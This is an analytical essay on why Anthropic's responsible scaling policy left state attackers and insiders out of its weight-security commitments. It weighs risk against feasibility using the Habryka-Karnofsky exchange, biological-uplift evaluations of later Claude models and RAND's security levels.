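In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centers, as Amazon and Google already did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, responded with a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). His argument starts from the policy's scope clause, which covers corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in many of the cloud companies' regions, so Habryka inferred that they held copies of the weights in many ordinary data centers. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff could alter access logs or redirect traffic, and would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

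Protecting a computer from someone in that position is very hard. Anthropic had published a paper on measures that would make such an attack harder, and Habryka took the paper as a sign that most data centers had not adopted them. He concluded that a competent team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. He put the chance at about 50% that at least one of the three had a team capable of this, and at about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

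Habryka considered two ways the policy might exclude such a theft. One was the exception for the ten or so non-state groups able to use zero-days. But a cloud company would not need a zero-day to get into its own building, and if Amazon and Google count as such groups, there are probably far more than ten. The other was the exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders, but Habryka and the people he consulted took "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic.

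Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then wrote in a short email that the May 2025 revision, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible, but Clinton first said that the protections applied in partners' data centers and then that the policy did not require them to stop this particular attack.

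Karnofsky also thought the attack was out of scope. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorized access to the weights, and he cited a similar usage by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He wrote that it made sense to treat such people as one group because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons. He added that extra protection against them would bring limited benefits, since a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

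Karnofsky thus justified leaving a group out by both the difficulty of defending against it and the small benefit of doing so. He claimed the benefit was small because authorized people were unlikely to steal the weights, whereas Anthropic's published reason for excluding states was that they would do little additional harm with them. He also doubted that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would approve a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. That argument works for business partners with reputations and contracts to lose, but not for foreign intelligence services, which steal secrets as part of their job.

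Karnofsky said his concern for models at this level was "primarily about individual or small groups of terrorists," and that they needed security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers." He said theft by a cloud company would not noticeably increase the relevant risks, although it might with more capable models. This is the clearest statement by someone who worked on the policy that risk analysis set the limit, and Anthropic's later actions support it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to match the danger more closely. Three months later, in version 3.0, Anthropic recommended that all developers of such models take precautions against opportunistic theft.

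His concern about terrorists explains why Anthropic left out states better than it explains the rest of the list. Corporate spies want a commercial advantage and have no obvious use for a pathogen, yet Anthropic put them in scope. It may have done so because a rival would value a model that can automate research, or because stolen weights might leak again. A simpler possibility is that it followed the usual classifications in computer security, such as RAND's, which group attackers by how hard they are to stop. If so, difficulty helped determine who was in scope, even though nobody at the company was trying to avoid a hard task.

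Habryka called leaving the cloud companies out a fine choice given the tradeoffs, and had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically aggressive. But he objected that readers could not have learned of the exclusion from the policy. He estimated that the footnote, as Karnofsky seemed to read it, excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

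The footnote concerned access to *systems that process* model weights, but Karnofsky had been reading it as authorized access to the weights themselves, which fewer people have. He said he did not know why Anthropic chose that wording, "even after asking around." Under his narrower reading, a data center technician with access to the machine but no permission to access the weights is back in scope, and Habryka replied that in that case his original accusation stood. Karnofsky answered that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was well protected against such people, but that the judgment was not his to make and he did not know all the details.

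The discussion did not settle the technical question. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon has designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have long defeated such protections.

Karnofsky's remark about the wording also shows how little anyone can now establish about the drafters' reasons. Anthropic had revised the footnote only six months earlier, while he was working full-time on the policy, and he still could not find out the reason for its wording. Anthropic wrote the scope clause before that revision, when he had barely started advising the company. His later explanations may explain well why the clause makes sense to him, but they are weaker evidence of its drafters' reasons.

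### Where the goals came from

In his February 2026 post, which discusses goal-setting most directly, Karnofsky wrote that the policy's goals had come from "abstract views of what risk mitigations would make risk low," rather than from what was ambitious and achievable. He wanted a policy to work as a forcing function, a public target that pushes a busy company to do something it would otherwise put off. In his experience this worked best when the target was "ambitious but achievable," as Anthropic's target of making its models resist jailbreaks had turned out to be.

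Taken at face value, this contradicts the feasibility explanation, because the people who set the goals would have asked what would make the world safe without considering whether a company could do it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave this account some indirect support when he commented on the post that responsible scaling policies had always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. People drafting a model for a law that would bind every company have less reason to limit it to what one company can manage.

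However, in his more detailed recollections, Karnofsky gave several reasons why he had supported setting goals this way in 2023. One was that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve, and he expected them to "push back on what wasn't" achievable. So even in this account, outside advocates proposed goals based on risk, and companies could then remove what they couldn't do. He did not say whether Anthropic removed anything for this reason. Its decision in October 2024 to drop the goal of making theft expensive for states could be an example, but his post doesn't confirm this.

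Another of Karnofsky's reasons counts against the feasibility explanation. He already believed in 2023 that companies could not protect weights from states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he thought it useful to agree first that such protection was desirable, work toward it, and "figure something out" later. At least one of the policy's intellectual authors was therefore willing to include a requirement he thought nobody could meet in time.

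The requirement he had in mind applied to later models, though, and promising it in 2023 placed no immediate burden on Anthropic. Anthropic had to meet ASL-3 within two years, but that standard excluded targeted attacks by states. By February 2026 the later requirement was close too, because Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic withdrew the requirement that month. It seems that infeasible goals could stay in the policy as long as Anthropic didn't have to meet them soon.

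Karnofsky also wrote that people at Anthropic had understood "ASL-3 security" in two ways. They disagreed about employees, not states. Some colleagues thought the company meant to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorized access to the weights, which he considered ambitious but not reasonably achievable, an "unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having." Others thought such people were out of scope, a reading he described as achievable but not very ambitious.

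Anthropic chose the easier interpretation in the May 2025 footnote. Karnofsky did not say that it did so because the harder one was unachievable, but his assessment makes feasibility a more likely explanation in the case of insiders than the policy's text alone does.

Anthropic reported at the launch that it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which make it harder to remove a very large file unnoticed. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would probably have met the easier interpretation without these limits. He considered them a pretty good bet and a reasonable use of energy, though open to debate. But he worried that prioritizing them and weight security had taken attention from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect the company against a wider range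 of attacks.

### How difficulty changed his priorities

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky stressed the danger of theft by states. In an interview reissued by 80,000 Hours, he said almost every story in which the future goes well requires that nobody evil steals the weights, and he included states among the possible thieves. He considered states very hard to stop, but thought the attempt worthwhile even if it only forced them to spend more money, take more risks and wait longer. A delay of some months might give the developer time to build a better system.

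In his 2026 post, he took responsibility for having emphasized weight security and still called it extremely important. He wrote that he had since gained a better sense of "just how difficult" it is to achieve against the strongest attackers, and that this affected what he thought most worth prioritizing. He did not say that states had less to gain than he once believed. The post does not explain the line drawn for Claude Opus 4, because it is about his own priorities and powerful future models. But it does show that difficulty alone could make defending against states a lower priority for the person who led the next revision.

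His earlier view also exposes a weakness in the feasibility explanation. If protection against states is a matter of degree, a company that can't stop them can still make theft slower and more expensive, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. Infeasibility would explain why Anthropic did not promise to stop states in October 2024, but not why it gave up the more modest goal. Perhaps the company did not know how to show that it had made theft expensive enough.

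Karnofsky weighs risk and feasibility together when setting a requirement, seeking the most risk reduction available "per unit of business pain." A company using this approach could leave out state attackers because defending against them does little good, because it is very expensive, or because the two reasons are sufficient only in combination. He presents this as his own approach and says the original goals came about differently. Company policy moved closer to his approach with version 3.0, which requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its plans for security and other safety work and describes the roadmap's goals as "ambitious, yet achievable."

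### Pressure on the risk assessment

Feasibility could also have influenced the exclusion through the tests meant to justify it. From March 2025, Anthropic checked its forecast about states partly by showing that its models were well below CBRN-4. A model that crossed that threshold would need protection that Karnofsky did not believe the company could provide. Anthropic would then have to pause or slow down on its own, which he expected to damage the company badly for little public benefit.

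He wrote that this put an "enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. GovAI lists the same problem among Anthropic's justifications for version 3.0, namely that a company has a reason not to reach a finding if its policy attaches very burdensome consequences to it.

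This is probably the most useful part of his testimony. Someone defending a company gains little by reporting that its safety assessments were under pressure to reach a particular conclusion, although here it also helped him argue for a looser policy. If he is right, risk analysis and feasibility were harder to separate inside Anthropic than they are on paper. The staff who judged that states had little to gain may have been sincere, but they also knew that the opposite judgment would demand the impossible. Whether their conclusion was correct depends on the test results, which outsiders can examine without knowing anyone's motives.

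His other statements need more caution, because each was convenient when he made it. In November 2025, he said the attack in question posed little risk while answering an accusation that Anthropic had broken its policy. Three months later, he defended a decision to withdraw commitments by saying that they had come from abstract ideas about safety and were never achievable. The statements don't contradict each other, since the first concerned models at the ASL-3 level and the second mostly concerned more capable ones. He had also been pushing for the revision since February 2025, three months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to any model, so he did not invent his objections to the old requirements after the fact.

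### What employees told Habryka

Habryka gave a different account of what Anthropic's staff believed. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he recalled employees telling him, at events and in conversation, that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. He said he had replied that such security was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Clinton, saying Clinton believed the company was on track.

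This is one critic's recollection, written after events had favored his prediction, and what he reports about Clinton is second-hand. He said Greenblatt could confirm how often he had complained, which would support his account of his own views but not of what employees told him. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about the October 2024 revision, a commenter had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would keep its original ASL-3 security commitments and asked whether they had changed.

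Anthropic's public statements make the recollection more believable, because employees who said the same in private would only have been repeating the company's position. Anthropic told Perrigo that it aimed to be able to deter states by ASL-4, and it had written in its policy that the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

If Habryka remembers correctly, many Anthropic staff apparently thought the company could stop states, given time. That counts against the simple feasibility explanation, that Anthropic excluded states because its staff thought it could never stop them. Feasibility could still plausibly explain the limit if Anthropic left states out of ASL-3 because it could not be ready for them by 2025, and included them in its plans for ASL-4 because it expected to be ready by then. That would also explain why Karnofsky, who had long doubted that such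 protection was achievable in time, began pushing for a new policy while the company was still publicly saying it aimed to provide that protection.

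## Whether tests support the claim that states gain little

Anthropic excluded states because it expected tests to show that they would gain little. Its test results for Claude Opus 4 agreed with that prediction, though the evidence was thin. About a year later, Anthropic concluded from its tests of Claude Mythos 5 that the model would probably help well-resourced expert teams develop new biological weapons, but it kept the same security standard.

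Theft by states adds little danger only if three things are true: a state weapons program with expert staff gains little from the weights, a program without such staff also gains little, and the theft does not lead to harm by anyone else. Anthropic designed its CBRN-4 tests around expert teams. Its trials with less experienced people provide only indirect evidence about programs without expert staff. No test of a model's abilities can measure whether the theft would lead to harm by others, because that depends on what governments and thieves do with the stolen weights.

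### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's best-controlled trial tested novices. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights would have. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the control group averaged 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Every participant made errors that counted as critical failures.

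Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger and applied ASL-3. This is slight evidence against the worry that pressure always pushed its assessments toward the convenient answer, although the ASL-3 protections were ready by then. No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 times, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of 4 times.

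Few other developers had comparable evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

The evidence about expert teams was much weaker. For ASL-4, Anthropic had one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity red-team Opus 4 over two days, trying to get its help with designing weapons. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as an unguarded version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered far below the threshold.

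Anthropic also gave the model unusual biology questions and computing tasks related to pathogens. On the questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic took the small difference as weak evidence that little had changed. It warned that comparing each model with the last could hide a gradual approach to a threshold. The question writers expected human experts to score about 10%, so both models were probably well above expert level on this test. On four of the six computing tasks, every model scored clearly too low to cause concern.

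These results make it unlikely that Opus 4 would have helped a first-rate weapons laboratory much, since a team of specialists has little use for a model that makes mistakes they would catch. But two days of work by one specialist is not much evidence about every government with a weapons program, and Anthropic did not compare a team using the model with a similar team working without it.

The novice trial can't fill this gap, because its measure of uplift doesn't work for experts. If an expert team scored 80% on the same task unaided (an invented figure), a perfect adviser could produce an uplift of only 1.25 times, even if the missing 20% was all that kept the team from building a working weapon.

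### The Mythos models

Anthropic tested later models more thoroughly. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports another round of tests meant to rule out ASL-4. A later card lists an ASL-4 virology uplift trial and red teaming with CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, so by then Anthropic no longer relied on a single outside specialist.

In 2026 the company replaced its two weapons thresholds with CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, for help with new ones. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the Opus series of the time, did not cross CB-2. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, at least a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. They thought it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. People who used it in a virology trial still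 made an average of 4.3 critical failures. *CB Threat Models* reports that in a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable.

Anthropic ran more kinds of trials on Mythos 5 in mid-2026. The table compares the human-participant tests most relevant to expert or state-like teams.

| Model and test | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
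|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, expert red teaming | One specialist, two days | None | Some uplift in at least one place |
| Mythos Preview, expert red teaming | At least 12 experts | None reported | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 |
| Mythos 5, new chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model | Three chemists with internet only | Significant uplift over the comparison group |
| Mythos 5, catastrophic biological scenarios | Five teams of three | None reported | Moderate to high uplift, by the teams' own account; every plan had critical gaps |
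| Mythos 5, crop protection exercise | Three general biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Three plant disease specialists, also with the model and an AI expert | Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams |

Anthropic considered the crop protection exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 abilities. The exercise used a defensive task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Outside graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic suggested that access to the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

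Six teams are too few to establish this. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it would not be very surprising if specialists still had a modest advantage. The time saved is also an estimate, because Anthropic did not have anyone do the work without AI.

The automated tests support the same conclusion. One was a biological design task that 57 people from the top of the relevant US job market had taken since 2018. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of human scores at prediction, and in one of its eight attempts it also produced a better design than any of the people had.

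Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though it called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Its main reasons were that the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and that it showed poor strategic judgment, such as carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work, so its evidence is limited to plans on paper.

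A model can fall short of CB-2, which requires it to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and still be valuable to a team that already employs specialists. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such teams and "materially increase their chances of success" at developing a new biological weapon. For new biological weapons, that assessment contradicted the forecast in the scope clause.

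Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold as Anthropic worded it before May 2026, depending on how destructive a weapon it could help make. Mowshowitz (2026), writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accused the company of having "moved some goalposts" with Mythos 5. He also credited the company with taking the problem very seriously in practice, because it severely restricted what ordinary users could ask about biology.

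The Mythos 5 results also undermine an assumption behind the scope clause, that people who know more have less to gain. In the chemistry tests, users with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to be a significant help "even (or perhaps especially) to experts in biology." An expert can recognize the model's good ideas, discard the bad ones and catch its arithmetic errors, while a novice may pursue a suggestion that won't work.

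Anthropic argued that the real danger was probably lower than the test scores suggested, noting that getting the best out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and repeated attempts. That is a good reason to worry less about most customers but not about a state program, which could assign scientists and AI engineers to the task for months and train the stolen weights further on its own data. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software could probably fix some weaknesses its testers had found, such as invented citations and a tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions.

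### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and limited the version without those blocks to vetted users. It kept its existing ASL-3 controls on the weights. It acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Better protections were under development.

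According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still treated nation-state attackers as beyond the scope of its weight security, even though Anthropic found that expert teams would gain materially. If risk analysis had set the limit, that finding should have brought states into scope. Their exclusion is stronger evidence that feasibility set the limit than the 2025 tests could have provided, although Anthropic made that decision almost two years after it wrote the clause.

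Anthropic did give risk-based reasons for going ahead. It did not think that such states were prioritizing theft of the weights, or that they were more likely to get access to them than to other models on the market. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model. These reasons concern how likely a theft is and how Anthropic compares with its competitors, whereas the scope clause relied on how little a successful thief would gain. A forecast that states won't try to steal the weights is also an odd basis for excluding states that specifically target the company, since those states do try.

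The August report separates known weapons from new ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups get little help with known weapons, because they could already make them, but may get some with new ones. He objected that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could already do it. A government might drop a weapons program that needs ten years and hundreds of staff but go ahead with one that needs two years and a small team.

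Anthropic also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a new weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 also at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. With about ten such actors, the combined chance is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range he gives. Mowshowitz thought several of these estimates were too low, especially for accidental release.

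In a calculation like this, doubling an expert team's chance of success doubles the total risk. Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5 would raise that chance, but they can't show by how much because no participant built anything.

Anthropic has reached the same judgment about later models. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty." According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it similar to Mythos 5. They thought it could do most of the steps but left narrow gaps, and none considered it equal to a world-leading expert. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* pointed out that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. Such tests are probably more realistic than multiple-choice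 questions, but they are expensive to repeat, and outsiders have to rely on summaries of the experts' views.

### States without expert teams

A result below CBRN-4 does not show how much a model would help a government that wants a weapon but has few scientists. The novice trial is more relevant. Its participants more than doubled their scores with Opus 4, and people with the same training would presumably gain as much if they worked for a ministry. Advice may even help government staff more than an isolated group of novices, because a government can supply the laboratories, money and protection from the police that such a group lacks.

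Such a government could also hire a few biologists. The closest test of this is probably the Mythos 5 trial on catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a PhD biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, which even a poor state could put together. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though none produced a plan without critical gaps. The trial is only suggestive, because it had five teams and they reported their own uplift, but it doesn't support the claim that a weak program gains little.

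In August, Anthropic cited a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Mowshowitz wrote that an uplift of that size would not worry him much, because AI speeds up most intellectual work. He worried more about models enabling people to do things they could not do at all before. That is more likely to happen in a weak program than in a strong one.

### What states have already used Claude for

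Anthropic's monitoring of its customers provides a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months, several of them by suspected state-sponsored groups. These users reached Claude through ordinary accounts, so they had to get around safeguards that someone who stole the weights could remove. Apart from one case of copying a model through its answers, they used models weaker than the Mythos class.

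The cases include both strong and weak states. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, which made an already skilled hacking unit faster. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Without Claude, the service might have needed a team of engineers to build it.

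Neither case involves biological weapons, but the forecast in the scope clause was not limited to them. The threat report also covers biological misuse. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before publication, called its findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

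Weapons developers who use a model evidently expect some benefit from it. Their use doesn't show that they got any, and a program may try a tool that takes little effort to use on the off chance that it helps. But it is harder to assume that state programs have no use for such models because they already have experts when some weapons developers are using them.

### Weights that a state passes on

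Even if a state gained nothing from the weights it stole, the theft could still be dangerous if the weights spread to others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers a similar case, in which an attacker steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards widely available, and a would-be bioterrorist then uses it. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the weights were hard to steal and the attacker would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down.

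These reasons are weaker when the thief is a state. In the same report, Anthropic said that theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers," but the states that its security standard excludes are among the most capable attackers outside that majority. Monitoring might catch a public website offering the model, but a government could give a copy to an allied militia without advertising it. Anthropic considered private sales of jailbreaks on the black market, but its list of threats has no entry for private sales of weights.

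A simple formula shows how much second-hand spread could matter:

added harm from state theft = p × (S + q × N)

Here p is the chance that a state steals the weights, S is the added harm the state then does itself, q is the chance that the weights then reach non-state groups, and N is the added harm those groups do if they get them.

In the case most favorable to Anthropic's prediction, the state gains nothing, so S = 0. With the invented values p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and N = 100 in arbitrary units of harm, the added harm is 0.2 × (0 + 0.1 × 100) = 2. With these numbers, leaving states out is as dangerous as accepting a 2% chance that a non-state group the standard is meant to stop steals the weights directly and does the same harm, which would also add 0.02 × 100 = 2.

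If Anthropic's controls had reduced the chance of direct theft to 1%, the route through a state would be twice as dangerous as direct theft. If q were 0.01 instead of 0.1, that route would add only 0.2 units, a fifth as much as direct theft. A company can therefore be right that states gain nothing and still be wrong to ignore them, depending on p and q. The value of p depends on how hard a company can make theft for a state. Nobody has measured q, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of it.

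There are good reasons to think q is small. A government that steals a valuable model loses its advantage if others get a copy, and a leak might reveal the theft. Terrorists who got a copy could also start a pandemic that kills the government's own citizens. A state with these concerns would probably guard the weights about as carefully as its other secrets.

But governments lose secrets too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak that year. Methods can also spread without a leak. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a way of running automated attacks in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. It found that by September 2026 the method had reached every class of attacker it investigated. This is weaker evidence than the loss of the hacking tools,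 because imitating a method is easier than obtaining a file of weights. A government that deliberately arms a friendly group might also value the weights partly because it can share them.

N may also differ between the two routes. A criminal gang that steals the weights might keep them for itself, while a public leak from a state would give them to everyone with suitable hardware. A private transfer to one militia would probably do much less harm than a public leak.

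### When open-weight models catch up

Another reply is that a theft soon stops mattering, because anyone can download an open-weight model that is almost as good. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, much as a thief can from a stolen one. How soon a theft stops mattering depends on how long open-weight models take to match the stolen model at biology, and general benchmark scores may be a poor guide to that.

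This reduces the harm a theft can add, but it doesn't justify excluding states in particular. A direct theft by criminals would matter less just as quickly, so the reply applies equally to attackers that Anthropic does try to stop. If a temporary lead is worth protecting from criminals, it may also be worth protecting from a government that could pass the weights on.

The reply is stronger against second-hand spread than against direct theft, because passing the weights on takes time. If a state keeps a stolen model to itself for a year and then loses control of it, the groups that receive it may get nothing better than the published models they could already download. A leak within weeks would still give them most of the model's lead over published ones. The danger remains in either case, since groups that can't get a stolen model may be able to do the same harm with a published one.

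Thieves could also steal a model that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intended only for internal use. Stealing that model's weights would probably give a thief a longer lead over open-weight models than stealing Mythos 5 would.

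## How hard protection against states is

Good defenses can reduce the danger of theft by a state by making the theft less likely to succeed. RAND's 2024 study of weight security defines five levels of protection. RAND concluded that reaching the highest, SL5, is "currently not possible," but SL5 concerns only the few operations that the most capable states put first. Anthropic's exclusion begins at ordinary targeted state operations, which belong to SL4, and the evidence about SL4 is much less clear. The SL5 conclusion therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic had no choice but to leave states out, as a common argument for the feasibility explanation holds.

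### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two studied insider threats.

The researchers used these interviews and published sources to compile their list of 38 attack methods, in nine categories that range from compromised passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work. For a few advanced methods, they relied on several experts' word that states had used them.

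The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with basic defenses. RAND generally placed each defense at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it counters, and revised the results in further rounds with the experts.

The scores are informed opinions, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND looked for a middle position, but a compromise between views this far apart is weak evidence of what a company could achieve.

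RAND is also less independent of the companies than it may appear. It thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, among its experts, and Karnofsky among those who helped with editing, review and strategy. People at AI companies know best what a measure would cost, but their employers would have to pay for it, so they may overstate the difficulty. Security specialists may have the opposite bias, since a serious threat makes their work more important.

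### From SL3 to SL5

Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows some of what the top three add.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Storage of weights | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
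| Protection at critical points | Hardened software interfaces | Hardware, because software alone is no longer trusted | Formal verification of key hardware |
| Checks on staff | Insider threat program | Advanced program with occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| RAND's estimate of time | About a year for most of its urgent recommendations | None | Perhaps five years |

The urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. Most belong to SL3 or below, so the one-year estimate is a rough guide to how long SL3 would take.

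SL5 is much harder to reach. A company would have to keep the weights disconnected from the outside world except when serving customers, and even approved staff should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND left out solutions that needed new research or might be impossible, but much of the equipment still had to be developed. It recommended building devices that hold the weights and answer requests without releasing them, like the sealed modules that banks and others use for encryption keys. It also expected a company to need help from the national security community.

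RAND thought the measures needed for SL5 might take five years to develop and deploy, but it did not claim that SL5 was impossible in principle. If work had started when the study came out, the measures might have been ready in about 2029, which made SL5 practically impossible for a model released in May 2025.

### Why the SL5 finding does not settle the matter

A company could have promised to stop standard state operations and excluded only the top-priority ones, but Anthropic excluded both. The finding about SL5 explains why it excluded top-priority operations, but not why it excluded standard ones.

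RAND wrote in the study that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles to defend an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor". This seems to support the broader claim, but RAND wrote it to explain why companies still had to develop parts of SL5. The sentence also doesn't address what a company could do with custom equipment and stricter practices.

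A better defense of the argument is that Anthropic can't choose how much effort a state puts into an attack. The leading AI developers are unusually valuable targets, and a government that badly wants their weights may make the theft one of its few top priorities, in which case SL4 would not be enough. This may well be true of the two or three most capable states. However, many other governments' intelligence services can run a competent targeted operation but have no SL5-class capacity, and a company at SL4 would probably stop most of their attempts.

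### What SL4 would cost

RAND did not estimate how long SL4 would take. SL4 includes everything in SL3, and SL5 includes everything in SL4, so RAND's estimates for SL3 and SL5 suggest that SL4 would take between one and five years, though neither figure was meant as a precise limit. A company that started in mid-2024 could have finished at any time from mid-2025 to mid-2029. Only the earliest dates in that range are close to the release of Claude Opus 4.

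The main obstacles are expense and disruption. At SL4, RAND wanted companies to shrink the part of their systems that attackers can reach until staff could check everything left, often by hand. It recommended special hardware for every external connection, a ban on unauthorized devices, and audits of the code inside all the hardware on staff devices. The security team would need experience with intelligence agencies, the ability to find zero-days, and the authority to refuse compromises with other departments. A company that rents computers from cloud providers would also need their cooperation, because some of these measures may require changes to data centers.

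SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a promising next step and feasible in the near term. RAND required it only "when available," so its immaturity did not by itself make SL4 infeasible.

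The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down work. Some insisted that weights could not be safe unless a company cut access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

Even a company that reached SL4 could not promise that a state would never succeed, because SL4 should stop *most* standard operations and a state can try again. If each attempt has a chance s of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

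1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

As a made-up example, if a standard state operation succeeds half the time against a company at SL3 and one time in ten against a company at SL4, the chance of a theft after two attempts is 75% at SL3 and 19% at SL4. After ten attempts, it is 99.9% and 65%. Moving to SL4 therefore helps a great deal if states rarely try, but less if they keep trying. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they are not in practice, since both sides may learn from a failed attack.

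Whether Anthropic could feasibly have included states depends on how much protection it had to provide. It could not have guaranteed that states would fail, however much it spent. But RAND's study supports, at most, the claim that making theft by a state much less likely would have been slow and expensive.

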